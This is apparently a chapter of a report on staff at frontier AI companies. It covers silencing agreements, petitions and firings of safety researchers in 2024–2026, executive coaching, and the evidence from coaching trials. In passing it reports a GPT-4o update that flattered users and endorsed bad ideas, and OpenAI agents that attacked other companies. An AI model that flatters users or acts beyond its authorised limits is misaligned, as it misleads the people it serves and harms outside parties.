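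The agreements gave former employees a financial incentive to stay silent. Someone with $3 million in vested shares who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing them would have faced an expected cost of $300,000 for speaking out, which even a calm person would take seriously. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. It also meant outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or was protecting their savings. Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing to sign, whatever the financial cost.

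On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

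Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. OpenAI had dropped its exit terms twelve days earlier, so those terms alone do not explain why its staff stayed anonymous. They may have feared losing their jobs, or may not yet have trusted the company's new policy.

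### The resignations of February 2026

Several well-known people left AI companies in the second week of February 2026. Journalists tended to report the departures together, although the reasons differed a lot. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. He wrote to colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He said he had seen this in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

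Sharma was senior enough to know whether people at Anthropic were under pressure to set aside their values, and he was leaving to study poetry rather than to join a competitor. His letter is good evidence that he felt this pressure, but very weak evidence about what it changed, because he did not name a decision in which Anthropic had set its values aside.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days later in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. Hitzig warned that OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The warning is specific enough for readers to check as the adverts develop.

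Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, but neither seems to have been protesting about safety. They posted friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

That same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that in January OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The stated reason was sexual discrimination, which Beiermeister denies, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle the dispute.

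Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* noted that most people at these companies still expected to steer AI without serious damage to society. Many of the employees who stayed quiet probably did so because they disagreed with Sharma, so silence alone does not show that an employee secretly shared his level of worry.

### Letters and the petition on pacing

Later that month, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter, some anonymously, backing Anthropic in its dispute with the US government over limits on military AI. Google's parent company had almost 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so fewer than one in a thousand had signed by then. In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged its chief executive to refuse classified military work, organisers told Bloomberg (*Google Staff Urge Pichai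 to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026).

The July petition on the pace of AI development, "Pacing the Frontier", was much larger. It had 1,134 signers when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Jacob Coxon signed it six weeks before he resigned.

The petition asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

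In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz admired the petition for saying about as much as it could while still attracting so many signatures. It did not mention extinction, for example. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants AI development to stop, complained that it was "softpedaling". Some signers evidently held views much more alarming than the text, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

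Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the petition, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so signing was hardly rebellious. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have been worried about future employers, the government or online abuse rather than their own managers.

The petition probably did the most to show worried people that they were not alone. Nanda, who had also signed the 2024 letter, was glad to find "consensus across labs", though "consensus" is too strong a word. One observer, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The staff numbers include many people in sales or administration, so the share of researchers who signed was presumably higher. The estimates do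 not show whether the remaining employees disagreed, never saw the petition or were afraid to sign.

### Decisions that changed after staff objected

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of senior researchers who, by the autumn, were openly challenging executives and influencing company policy. They had this power because few people can do their work and rivals would gladly hire them. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

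The table lists the clearest cases in which OpenAI or its leaders changed course after staff objected.

| Decision | What staff had done | Another likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped its exit terms (May 2024) | Raised concerns after Vox's report | The report was embarrassing |
| Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group (September 2026) | Criticised the group openly | The public was turning against the AI industry |
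| OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California (2026) | Pushed the company to work with lawmakers | Some regulation looked inevitable, so it made sense to shape it |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. This is a plausible explanation for its positions on the two bills, since OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies that summer. It explains less about the donation, because Brockman was free to make it regardless of how OpenAI's models behaved. Some of the company's own researchers had criticised the group he planned to fund.

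These decisions concerned contracts, politics and law. None determined how long OpenAI tested a model or whether it released one. Altman came closer to such a decision on 12 September, when he promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access. He made the promise four days after Coxon resigned, but he was also following Anthropic.

Staff pressure does not always favour more oversight, either. In November 2023, employees' threats to quit helped Altman return over the board's objections.

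### Who can afford to speak

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him about three weeks later, together with Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. All three had posted about the dangers of AI that month.

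OpenAI said that the safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He answered that "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

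Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed with the letter's recommendations.

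Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing work that managers had encouraged, especially if the rule is new or unclear. But the effect on other staff depends mostly on what they believe happened. *Breaking the silence*, a 2026 paper on workplace mistreatment, explains that psychological safety depends partly on how an organisation has treated people who spoke up before.

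Korbak and two co-authors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three have a stake in this claim, but they also know the people concerned. The firings did not silence everyone, since people familiar with OpenAI's internal debates still talked to Mills for the November report on unreleased models.

The events of 2026 showed that some people inside frontier AI companies speak openly about the danger. Senior staff have signed their names to estimates of the chance that their own products will kill everyone, which would be astonishing in most industries. It is much less clear that a junior evaluator will tell a manager that next week's launch should wait. Unlike a general warning that AI is dangerous, saying that a test was inadequate accuses the colleague who ran it.

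The people who spoke also had unusual protection. A famous researcher who loses a job can have another within days. A contractor, or an engineer whose visa depends on the job, may lose far more, and journalists are less likely to hear about it. The petition's signers came mainly from four companies, and Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing from the list. Its staff may have disagreed with the petition or felt less able to sign it.

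More public warnings may be a sign of a healthy company that lets its staff talk freely, but they may also mean that the danger has grown or that internal channels have failed. An evaluator who persuades a manager to fix a problem has no reason to post about it. Coxon's resignation isn't a good example of a failed channel, since he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

The next large petition could give some indication of whether OpenAI's staff have become more afraid. If a much larger share of them withhold their names than in July, the firings would be one likely reason, though a more confrontational petition would also lead more people to withhold their names.

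## The argument for coaching and supporting AI developers

An employee who is afraid to tell a manager about a worrying test result may be willing to tell a coach. Executive coaching uses regular confidential conversations to help a leader reach chosen goals, and is not treatment for a mental disorder. Joe Hudson, the coach most closely associated with the AI industry, works with the leaders of OpenAI's research, computing and infrastructure teams. He thinks people outside the companies should treat AI developers more kindly, because the developers' state of mind will affect what they build.

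Hudson used to work in international stock lending and venture capital, and at one time meditated 12 hours a day, according to The Logan Bartlett Show's *The Leadership Coach Sam Altman and Top AI Teams Trust*. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman's Career Coach Teaches AI Bosses 'Emotional Clarity'* (2026) reported that OpenAI sends a car every other week to drive him 55 miles from his home. Altman has endorsed him on the website of Hudson's company, Art of Accomplishment, writing, "I truly enjoy working with him". Hudson expected to work with OpenAI's teams for another four years when he appeared on SHRM's *Leading with Wisdom*, a podcast for human-resources managers.

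Podcast hosts often introduce him as a coach to executives at several AI companies, but Every's *The Man Inside the Minds of the People Building AGI* (2025) describes him as a coach to executives at OpenAI. He told Every that he coaches only at that company because coaching at several would be a conflict of interest, but that many people from the other companies take his courses.

### Thoughts, emotions and the nervous system

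Hudson usually starts with an ordinary business problem and moves on to whatever habit keeps the client from solving it. Suppose a researcher has run out of ideas. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Coaching the Creators*, a podcast episode from September 2025, he described three levels at which he would work with such a person:

- Thoughts. The researcher learns to doubt the inner voice that keeps finding fault. Hudson compares it to a boss who stands over people all day telling them to work harder.
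- Emotions. Hudson often finds blocked anger behind a lack of ideas, and helps clients express it without attacking anybody. He thinks people who constantly rehearse disasters are avoiding their fear and helplessness, so he tries to get them to feel both.
- The nervous system. The researcher practises relaxing and enjoying simple pleasures, which Hudson believes tells the body that it is safe.

Hudson (2026), in *The new inner game*, called the goal emotional clarity, "the ability to feel what you're feeling without being run by it". His example was a chief executive whose company never ended a project. Reorganising the company had not helped. Hudson asked when the executive had last said no to somebody in private life, and concluded that the obstacle was a fear of disappointing people. After they had worked on this fear, the company cut 40 per cent of its active projects within six months.

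In a similar case involving safety, a manager who hates disappointing colleagues might refuse to move a launch date, even after a bad test result. But the only account of the chief executive comes from the coach, and a company with too many projects might have cut them without the coaching.

Hudson's neuroscience is loose. He assigns thought to the prefrontal cortex, decisions to an emotional "mammalian" brain and feelings of safety to a "reptilian" nervous system. This resembles an old theory in which evolution added newer brain layers on top of older ones. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) explained that this theory is wrong because all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, which evolution modified instead of adding new ones.

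Hudson also says that removing the brain's "emotional center" would leave a person's IQ intact but make it take half an hour to choose a pen. This sounds like the patients the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994), one of whom spent almost half an hour weighing two appointment dates. But these patients had damage to the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, the region that Hudson assigns to thought. Their cases are good evidence that people need emotion to make decisions, but they do little to support his map of the brain or his claim that every decision is emotional.

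Some of his numbers are doubtful too. In one interview he says the Mayo Clinic found that people have 60,000 thoughts a day, and in another he says it found 50,000. Tseng and Poppenk (2020) used brain scans to estimate about 6,200. These problems mean the neuroscience adds little support for the coaching, but they don't show that the coaching fails, since a technique can work even if its inventor explains it wrongly.

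### What Hudson says about his clients

Hudson told The Cognitive Revolution that AI researchers tend to be kind but "extremely defined by their work". He said they take criticism of their research as personally as a celebrity might take being called ugly. He thinks this makes them less inventive, because people who need every idea to be good become reluctant to try strange ones.

Hudson sees a different habit in leaders generally. Many learned as children that they couldn't depend on anyone, so they take over other people's work and then complain of being lonely. He finds this odd, given that thousands of employees may be wondering every day what the leader thinks of them. At an AI company, such a leader might overrule a careful evaluator, but might also read the evaluator's report more closely than anyone else would.

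Managers in AI also seem to Hudson to be optimistic without having looked hard at history. Early in his career, he met a radio pioneer who had once expected broadcasting to educate people and bring humanity together, but much of it became advertising and shock jocks. Hudson expects AI, like most technologies, to do both good and harm.

His most reassuring claim is that he has never met anyone in AI who doesn't go home and worry about whether the work is good for humanity. Bloomberg Law quoted him as calling everyone he had met at AI companies "a sweetheart". He has talked to far more of these people in private than most outsiders. But those who sign up for courses on their emotions are probably more reflective than their colleagues, and a coach would be unlikely to tell a reporter if he disliked his clients. Caring about humanity doesn't prevent motivated reasoning, and may encourage it if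 people take their good intentions as evidence that their product is safe.

He was less flattering about a few people who, judging by how they spent their time, mainly wanted to be first. He also noticed that the early worry about AI killing everyone had given way to questions about jobs, purpose and whether chatbots make people better. He feared these smaller problems would distract developers from the bigger ones. A year later, though, Coxon and several Anthropic researchers were warning publicly about extinction.

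### From calmer leaders to better decisions

Hudson's remarks amount to an argument that coaching AI leaders makes the world safer:

1. A few people make the decisions that matter most.
2. Emotions they have not acknowledged distort those decisions.
3. Coaching reduces the distortion.
4. Their decisions therefore improve.

The argument's first step is roughly right for releases. At Anthropic, two people decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Hudson's clients at OpenAI include people who oversee computing power, which matters because a safety team without enough chips can't run its experiments. But evaluators decide what those leaders read. Hudson's own practice is also small, full and open by invitation only, according to Art of Accomplishment.

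The benefit of coaching one leader depends on whether the others make the same mistakes. Suppose three leaders can each veto a training run, and each has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a danger. If they err independently, all three will overlook it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Coaching that halves one leader's chance of error reduces this to 0.4 per cent. But if the same launch pressure makes all three overlook the danger together, they will miss it 20 per cent of the time, and the same coaching reduces this to 10 per cent. So coaching one leader helps most when the group shares a blind spot. This is also a reason not to give the whole group the same coach, who may have blind spots too.

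The second step has better support than Hudson's brain science does. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), Yip and Côté made some people anxious about something unrelated to the choice they faced. The anxiety reduced risk-taking more among people who were poor at understanding emotions than among those who were good at it. The difference disappeared in a second experiment when the researchers told participants where their anxiety came from. Seo and Barrett (2007) followed 101 investors through 20 days of simulated trading. Those who could tell their feelings apart made better decisions, as did those with more intense feelings.

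The trading study found only a correlation, and the experiments were designed so that the anxiety was unrelated to the decision. A researcher's fear of a model that hides its mistakes is about the decision the researcher has to make. That fear may be too strong or too weak, but it comes from a real test result.

For the third step, Hudson reports that one of his company's programmes reduced participants' negative self-talk by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant finished with a better score than about five-sixths of participants had at the start. This is a large change, but he mentions no comparison group. People often start a course when they feel unusually bad and would have improved somewhat without it. They may also report progress because they have put time and money into the programme. Most importantly, someone can become kinder to themselves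 without becoming better at judging risk. Trials of coaching are better evidence, but they too have mostly measured things other than judgment of risk.

The last step of the argument fails if the distortion was making the leader more careful. A leader who overestimates the chance that a rival will launch first may wait longer after calming down, but one who exaggerated the danger of the company's own model may release it sooner. Coaching also does not change the company's share price or its rival's progress.

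The coach's beliefs about the race therefore matter. Hudson told The Cognitive Revolution that caution "would be fantastic", but that asking everybody to slow down is unworkable. He thinks people who believe their company will build AI more virtuously than others have an "obligation to win", and that critics should ask how to move quickly with safety. He answered "Absolutely not" when the host asked whether a leading company would ever stand down because it didn't know what was best for humanity.

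OpenAI has since paused frontier training twice, and Anthropic has delayed a model. Both companies are still building more powerful AI, so Hudson's prediction still holds, but slowing down has proved more practical than he suggested. A coach who thinks speed is unavoidable has little reason to question a client's reasoning about the AI race, which may be what most needs questioning.

### Encouragement and shame

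Hudson's second claim is that the public should support AI developers rather than shame them. He compares developers to women giving birth, and asks what good it would do a baby if a crowd stood outside the hospital shaming the mother. He would like AI companies to receive 20,000 letters thanking their staff for trying to make AI good for humanity. He also finds it "fascinating" that people who fear AI will mistreat humanity treat AI developers in much the same way.

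His host raised the subject during hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices. That September, Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Neither company gave the strikers what they asked for. This only weakly supports Hudson's view, because the strikers were asking the companies to abandon their main business strategy, and 20,000 friendly letters would probably have failed too.

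Hudson argues that shame "is designed to stop behavior", not to create it, and that it is bad even at stopping it. The hunger strikers did want to stop behavior, so they and Hudson disagree about whether shame works. His evidence is mostly everyday experience, such as Americans failing to shame each other out of their politics.

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, the feeling of having done something bad, from shame, the feeling of being a bad person. Every's interviewer suggested this distinction to Hudson, who accepted part of it but thought that people get stuck in both, and more so in shame. Research presents guilt more favourably than Hudson does. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez questioned 476 jail inmates and later checked whether they reoffended in their first year after release. Inmates prone to guilt reoffended less. Those prone to shame tended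 to blame other people, and blaming others was associated with more reoffending. Among inmates who did not blame others, however, proneness to shame was associated with less reoffending.

Leach and Cidam (2015) combined 90 samples in *When Is Shame Linked to Constructive Approach Orientation?* and found that shame was associated with more constructive behaviour when people could repair the failure or their reputation, and with less when they could not. If this applies to AI developers, telling them "you released this model without finishing the tests" should work better than "you are a murderer", because they can still finish the tests. Whether it applies is very uncertain, because the evidence comes from jail inmates and volunteers in psychology studies, not people running AI companies.

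Public criticism has changed what AI companies do. Besides the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, there are at least two good examples:

- In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users mocked it publicly, and within days the company withdrew it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had launched anyway because other results looked good. It promised to let such concerns block launches in future.
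- In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the business. It said it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have taken it to court, so legal power may have mattered more than criticism.

The GPT-4o case is more useful because it concerned a model release and produced a new rule. The complaints were mostly about the product, which OpenAI could fix quickly.

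Criticism can also work by driving away customers, which gives a company an incentive to behave differently whether its staff feel guilty, ashamed or unfairly treated. In August 2026 Fortune described the Hugging Face hack as a PR crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. OpenAI announced a pause in training that month, but it also had obvious technical reasons to pause, so the bad publicity may have contributed little.

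Threats and violence are a separate pressure. In early April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, someone firebombed Altman's home in San Francisco at night. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with the attack and with then trying to smash his way into OpenAI's headquarters. He had a manifesto naming AI executives as targets. Two days later, someone else drove past the house and shot at it.

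Within hours of the firebombing, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He had been talking about the dangers of AI for years and announced no safety measure in the post, so his statement is not a sign that the attack had worked. An attack also gives executives a reason to spend less time near strangers and share less about their plans, which would make peaceful criticism harder. Hunger strikers who harm only themselves and users who complain about a chatbot do not deserve blame for the attack.

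Hudson is probably right that people listen better to critics who seem to wish them well. But if his letters thank every developer for good intentions, a team that delays a launch gets the same reward as a team that rushes one. A letter thanking a named company for delaying a model would do more to encourage the behavior the writer wants. Hudson's own advice to reward developers for the good things they do supports such a letter better than it supports his 20,000 general thank-you notes.

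### Therapists and coaches for safety researchers

Other practitioners concentrate on people who work on AI safety, many of whom don't have a generous employer. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, describes six typical clients under invented names. Alex quits a job at a company that fights ageing, believing that AI will either cure ageing or kill everyone, and wonders whether to keep flossing. Bella feels she has no control over what happens. Chang has a tattoo of a paperclip, a symbol of runaway AI, but his relatives don't share his interest. Dmitry works until he burns out, and Ezra feels too stupid to contribute. Francesca finds the arguments for catastrophe convincing, but doubts herself because many eminent scientists are unworried.

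Ivanov later told a commenter that these problems also occur outside AI safety but are much more common among his clients who work in it. His list is therefore more useful as a guide for therapists than as evidence of psychological problems unique to the field.

Bella's story is the best argument for specialists. One therapist treated her fear as irrational, which made her more anxious. A therapist who knew the field could help her live with the uncertainty without trying to talk her out of her fear. Francesca needs something else, because whether the eminent scientists are right is a question about evidence. A therapist who settled it for her, in either direction, would be going beyond therapy.

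*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that testers can also suffer mental harm from playing malicious users to draw harmful answers out of a model. A person who spends all day pretending to be an abuser might want some help, and this reason for offering support doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Some people on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, think the field badly neglects this sort of support. They argue that stress and defeatism waste researchers' time, and that the field loses years of experience whenever a senior person burns out. Another argument is that frightened people may do something desperate. After the Hugging Face attack, some began to say that humanity had entered the "endgame", and if that belief spreads, a few who hold it might act in ways that damage the whole field. Supporters of these arguments admit that they rest on anecdote.

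Support would cost little by the industry's standards. The EA Forum post *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* gives a guess of about $300,000 for a set of services including regular therapy. Yet the coach Jared Lucas raised nothing when he asked for donations to subsidise three months of coaching for 15 to 20 alignment researchers.

A shortage of money may not be the main obstacle. One directory for the effective altruism community lists 80 coaches and therapists, and Rethink Wellbeing offers free group courses but struggles to reach people who might want them. One coach with nearly five years' experience had received only about a dozen enquiries from that community outside its conferences. Researchers may not know that help exists, may be too busy, or may not want it. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* had gathered resources for them by 2023, so another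 list would probably not change much.

Secrecy makes it harder for AI developers to find suitable support. An employee who has seen an alarming result in an unreleased model may not be free to describe it to an outside therapist. A counsellor employed by the company could hear the details, but the employee might worry about who else will hear them. Friends in the field understand the problem without an explanation, but they may share the employee's fears, and in a small community one of them may soon be deciding on the employee's job application.

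### Whose goals a coach serves

A coach who challenges a chief executive too hard can lose the client, which gives even honest coaches a reason to see their clients' plans in a good light. Hudson's refusal to coach rival companies deals with only one conflict of interest. If OpenAI were about to release a model too early, he would still have to decide how much he was willing to upset the people who keep inviting him back.

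He also believes that a coach should follow the client's goals. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it is unethical to decide what is best for people and coach them towards it, although he would turn away anyone whose goal he thought wrong. He doesn't take responsibility for what clients do, because he thinks that would treat them as puppets. These rules are sensible when a client is deciding whether to change jobs. They are incomplete when the decision could hurt millions of other people, because neither the coach nor the client has agreed to represent them.

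Coaching may simply help AI companies work faster. In a 2026 essay, Hudson promises readers an "unfair advantage" and recommends that teams measure their pace each week. Art of Accomplishment's *Meet Joe Hudson* says that ambition and inner work "fuel each other to new heights". If coaching helps a research team reach a dangerous capability two months early, the people designing safeguards have two months less to finish them. The same coaching might make the team's leader more willing to hear bad news, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Coaching safety staff carries less of this risk, because their extra output is mostly safety work.

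A developer may also feel guilty for a good reason. Hudson told Every that he had worked with billionaires and ambassadors, and that a heavy sense of responsibility consistently made their decisions worse. He dislikes the word "should", which he thinks motivates people through shame. Some developers may be too weighed down by responsibility to think. But others may feel bad because they approved something they ought to have stopped, and they need to act on that feeling before they get rid of it.

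Hudson would probably agree with some of this. He wants clients to feel their fear, asks whether their daily actions match who they want to be, and thinks that staff who listen to their own concerns will make AI safer. Coaching should be judged by what clients do after the fear has eased. When Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that fear and the promise of equity had kept them quiet, they also refused to give him control of OpenAI. A coach who had only helped them feel calmer about his terms would have served them, and perhaps everyone else, badly.

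## What trials of coaching and workplace support have found

Coaching might help people feel better, do their jobs better or make safer decisions, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A coached evaluator could sleep well and run more tests while still accepting a weak explanation for a strange result. Most coaching trials have asked people how they feel, and fewer have measured job performance. No published trial seems to have measured safety decisions at an AI company, so the evidence comes from trials with physicians, students, managers and shop workers.

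### Coaching trials taken together

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). For example, if uncoached evaluators catch 20 of 30 planted faults on average, and about two-thirds of them catch between 15 and 25, the standard deviation is about 5. If coached evaluators catch 22.5 on average, the effect size is 0.5. A randomly chosen coached evaluator would then do better than a randomly chosen uncoached one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if coaching had no effect.

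*What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?* (De Haan and Nilsson, 2023) pooled 36 randomised trials with 2,528 participants. The average effect was 0.59 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen coached person would do better than a randomly chosen uncoached person about 66 times in 100. But four-fifths of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and small trials that find no effect often go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.32, or about 59 times in 100.

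The size of the effect also depended on who did the measuring:

| Source of the measure | Samples | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own reports | 27 | 1,516 | 0.62 |
| Ratings by colleagues or other observers | 8 | 387 | 0.29 |
| Objective measures | 8 | 331 | 0.89 |

Observers noticed less than half as much improvement as the people who were coached, who may rate themselves generously after several hours of a coach's attention. The figure for objective measures is large but very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 1.53. De Haan and Nilsson thought that one study had inflated it. In that study, nurses learned life-support skills from coaches who were also their line managers, which is very different from a confidential conversation about a leader's goals.

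Only seven of the samples, with 343 people in total, consisted of leaders. Their average effect was 0.54, with a range from just below zero to 1.09. The evidence for executive coaching is therefore more limited than the overall total suggests.

One of the trials, by Passmore and Velez, measured something close to safety. It compared the insurance claims, mileage and driving convictions of 163 coached drivers with those of 164 others, and found an effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. De Haan and Nilsson left this trial out when they compared types of measure, because the coaches were mainly driving instructors. That is reasonable in a review of workplace coaching, but it means their figure of 0.89 for objective measures doesn't include this result.

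Results also varied a lot between trials. De Haan and Nilsson estimated, before correcting for unpublished studies, that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 1.38. An AI company is a new setting, so coaching there might help a great deal or do slight harm.

### Coaching for tired physicians

*Effect of a Professional Coaching Intervention on the Well-being and Distress* (Dyrbye, Shanafelt and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the more relevant trials, because physicians, like people building frontier AI, work long hours and make decisions that can kill people. The researchers enrolled the first 88 volunteers from 764 eligible physicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and randomly assigned half to coaching. These physicians had six telephone sessions over five months, totalling 3.5 hours and costing about $1,400 per physician. The other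 half could have the same amount of coaching afterwards.

Emotional exhaustion, scored from 0 to 54, fell by 5.2 points in the coached group and rose by 1.5 points in the waiting group. The share of physicians with burnout symptoms fell by 17 percentage points in the coached group and rose by 5 points in the waiting group. Quality of life and resilience also improved with coaching. Job satisfaction, engagement and the sense of meaning in work did not improve significantly more in the coached group than in the waiting group.

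All of these results came from questionnaires, and the physicians knew which group they were in. The coached group also happened to start more exhausted, at 32.8 points against 29.0, and people with unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average. By the end, the groups averaged roughly 27.6 and 30.5, a gap of about 3 points. That is less than half of the 6.7-point difference in how much they changed, and the true benefit probably lies between those two figures. The coached physicians' average score was still just above 27, the threshold for high exhaustion.

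The choice of measure also affects how large this trial's benefit appears. The 6.7-point difference in exhaustion is an effect size of about 0.6, but De Haan and Nilsson entered the trial in their analysis at 0.12. They included only one outcome from each trial, and here they probably used resilience, since that result works out to 0.12.

Dyrbye and colleagues did not count medical errors in their trial, so it did not test whether coaching prevents them. They cited earlier studies in which physicians who scored one point higher on exhaustion reported 5 to 6 per cent more major errors. If exhaustion caused those errors, a 6.7-point improvement would mean about 30 per cent fewer errors. But the earlier studies relied on physicians' own reports of their mistakes, and a physician who has just harmed a patient may be exhausted because of the error.

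Later trials have had mixed results. *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being* (Kiser, Sterns and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 138 physicians, which found less burnout and more engagement after three months of coaching by other physicians. *Medical students: They're not just little doctors!* reports a trial of four months of online group coaching for 390 medical students. It found no effect on burnout or imposter syndrome, though the students became kinder to themselves. This suggests that group sessions may not relieve the imposter feelings common in Greenberg's survey. It also shows that people can become less self-critical, as Hudson reports of his participants, without becoming less burned out.

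### Wellbeing programmes for whole workforces

Cheaper support, such as apps and stress-management classes, has a poorer record. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) compared participants in such programmes with non-participants, using survey data on 46,336 British workers in 233 organisations. Fleming wrote in HR Magazine that there were 11 types of programme, including mindfulness and resilience training. Participants appeared no better off on any of several measures of wellbeing.

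The survey compared workers at only one point in time, so it can't show that the programmes failed. Unhappy workers may be more likely to sign up. If participants started 0.3 standard deviations below their colleagues in wellbeing, and a programme raised their wellbeing by that amount, the survey would show no difference. Fleming examined this problem and still concluded that the programmes were not giving workers what they needed to cope with their jobs.

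In *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), Song and Baicker studied almost 33,000 employees of a large American warehouse retailer. They randomly chose 20 of its 160 worksites to receive a programme on nutrition, exercise and stress. After 18 months, employees at those sites were more likely to say that they exercised regularly and managed their weight. But Song and Baicker found no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending, absence or job performance.

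These results look weaker than those for coaching partly because a class gives everybody the same advice instead of addressing each person's problems. Volunteers for coaching also often have more room to improve. Of the physicians assigned to coaching, 73 per cent had symptoms of burnout at the start. Song and Baicker also compared whole worksites, including employees who didn't take part. If a third of a workforce takes part and each participant improves by 0.6, the average improvement across the workforce is only 0.2. Finally, gratitude for the attention can improve people's answers to a questionnaire, but not their medical and employment records.

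So the gap is not good evidence that coaching is the better treatment. If an AI company offered coaching to everyone and measured its effect on absence and job performance, the results might be much closer to Song and Baicker's.

### Meditation, sunk costs and guilt

Some experiments have tested judgement directly, using meditation instead of coaching. Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014), in *Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation*, studied the sunk-cost bias, the habit of continuing with something because of money or effort one can't get back. Some participants listened to a 15-minute recording that guided them to focus on their breathing, while others let their minds wander. Those who had meditated were less likely to let past spending influence their decisions in hypothetical business situations.

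This resembles the problem of the team lead who doesn't want to drop a feature after months of work. But the samples were modest, the choices had no real consequences, and Staw's related experiment on escalation of commitment has been hard to replicate. Before relying on the result, a company should want a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their analysis plan in advance.

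Hafenbrack and colleagues found signs that meditation worked by making people think less about the past and future, which reduced their negative feelings. Focusing on the present should help someone ignore wasted money, but it could be a disadvantage when they have to judge whether a model will cause harm next year.

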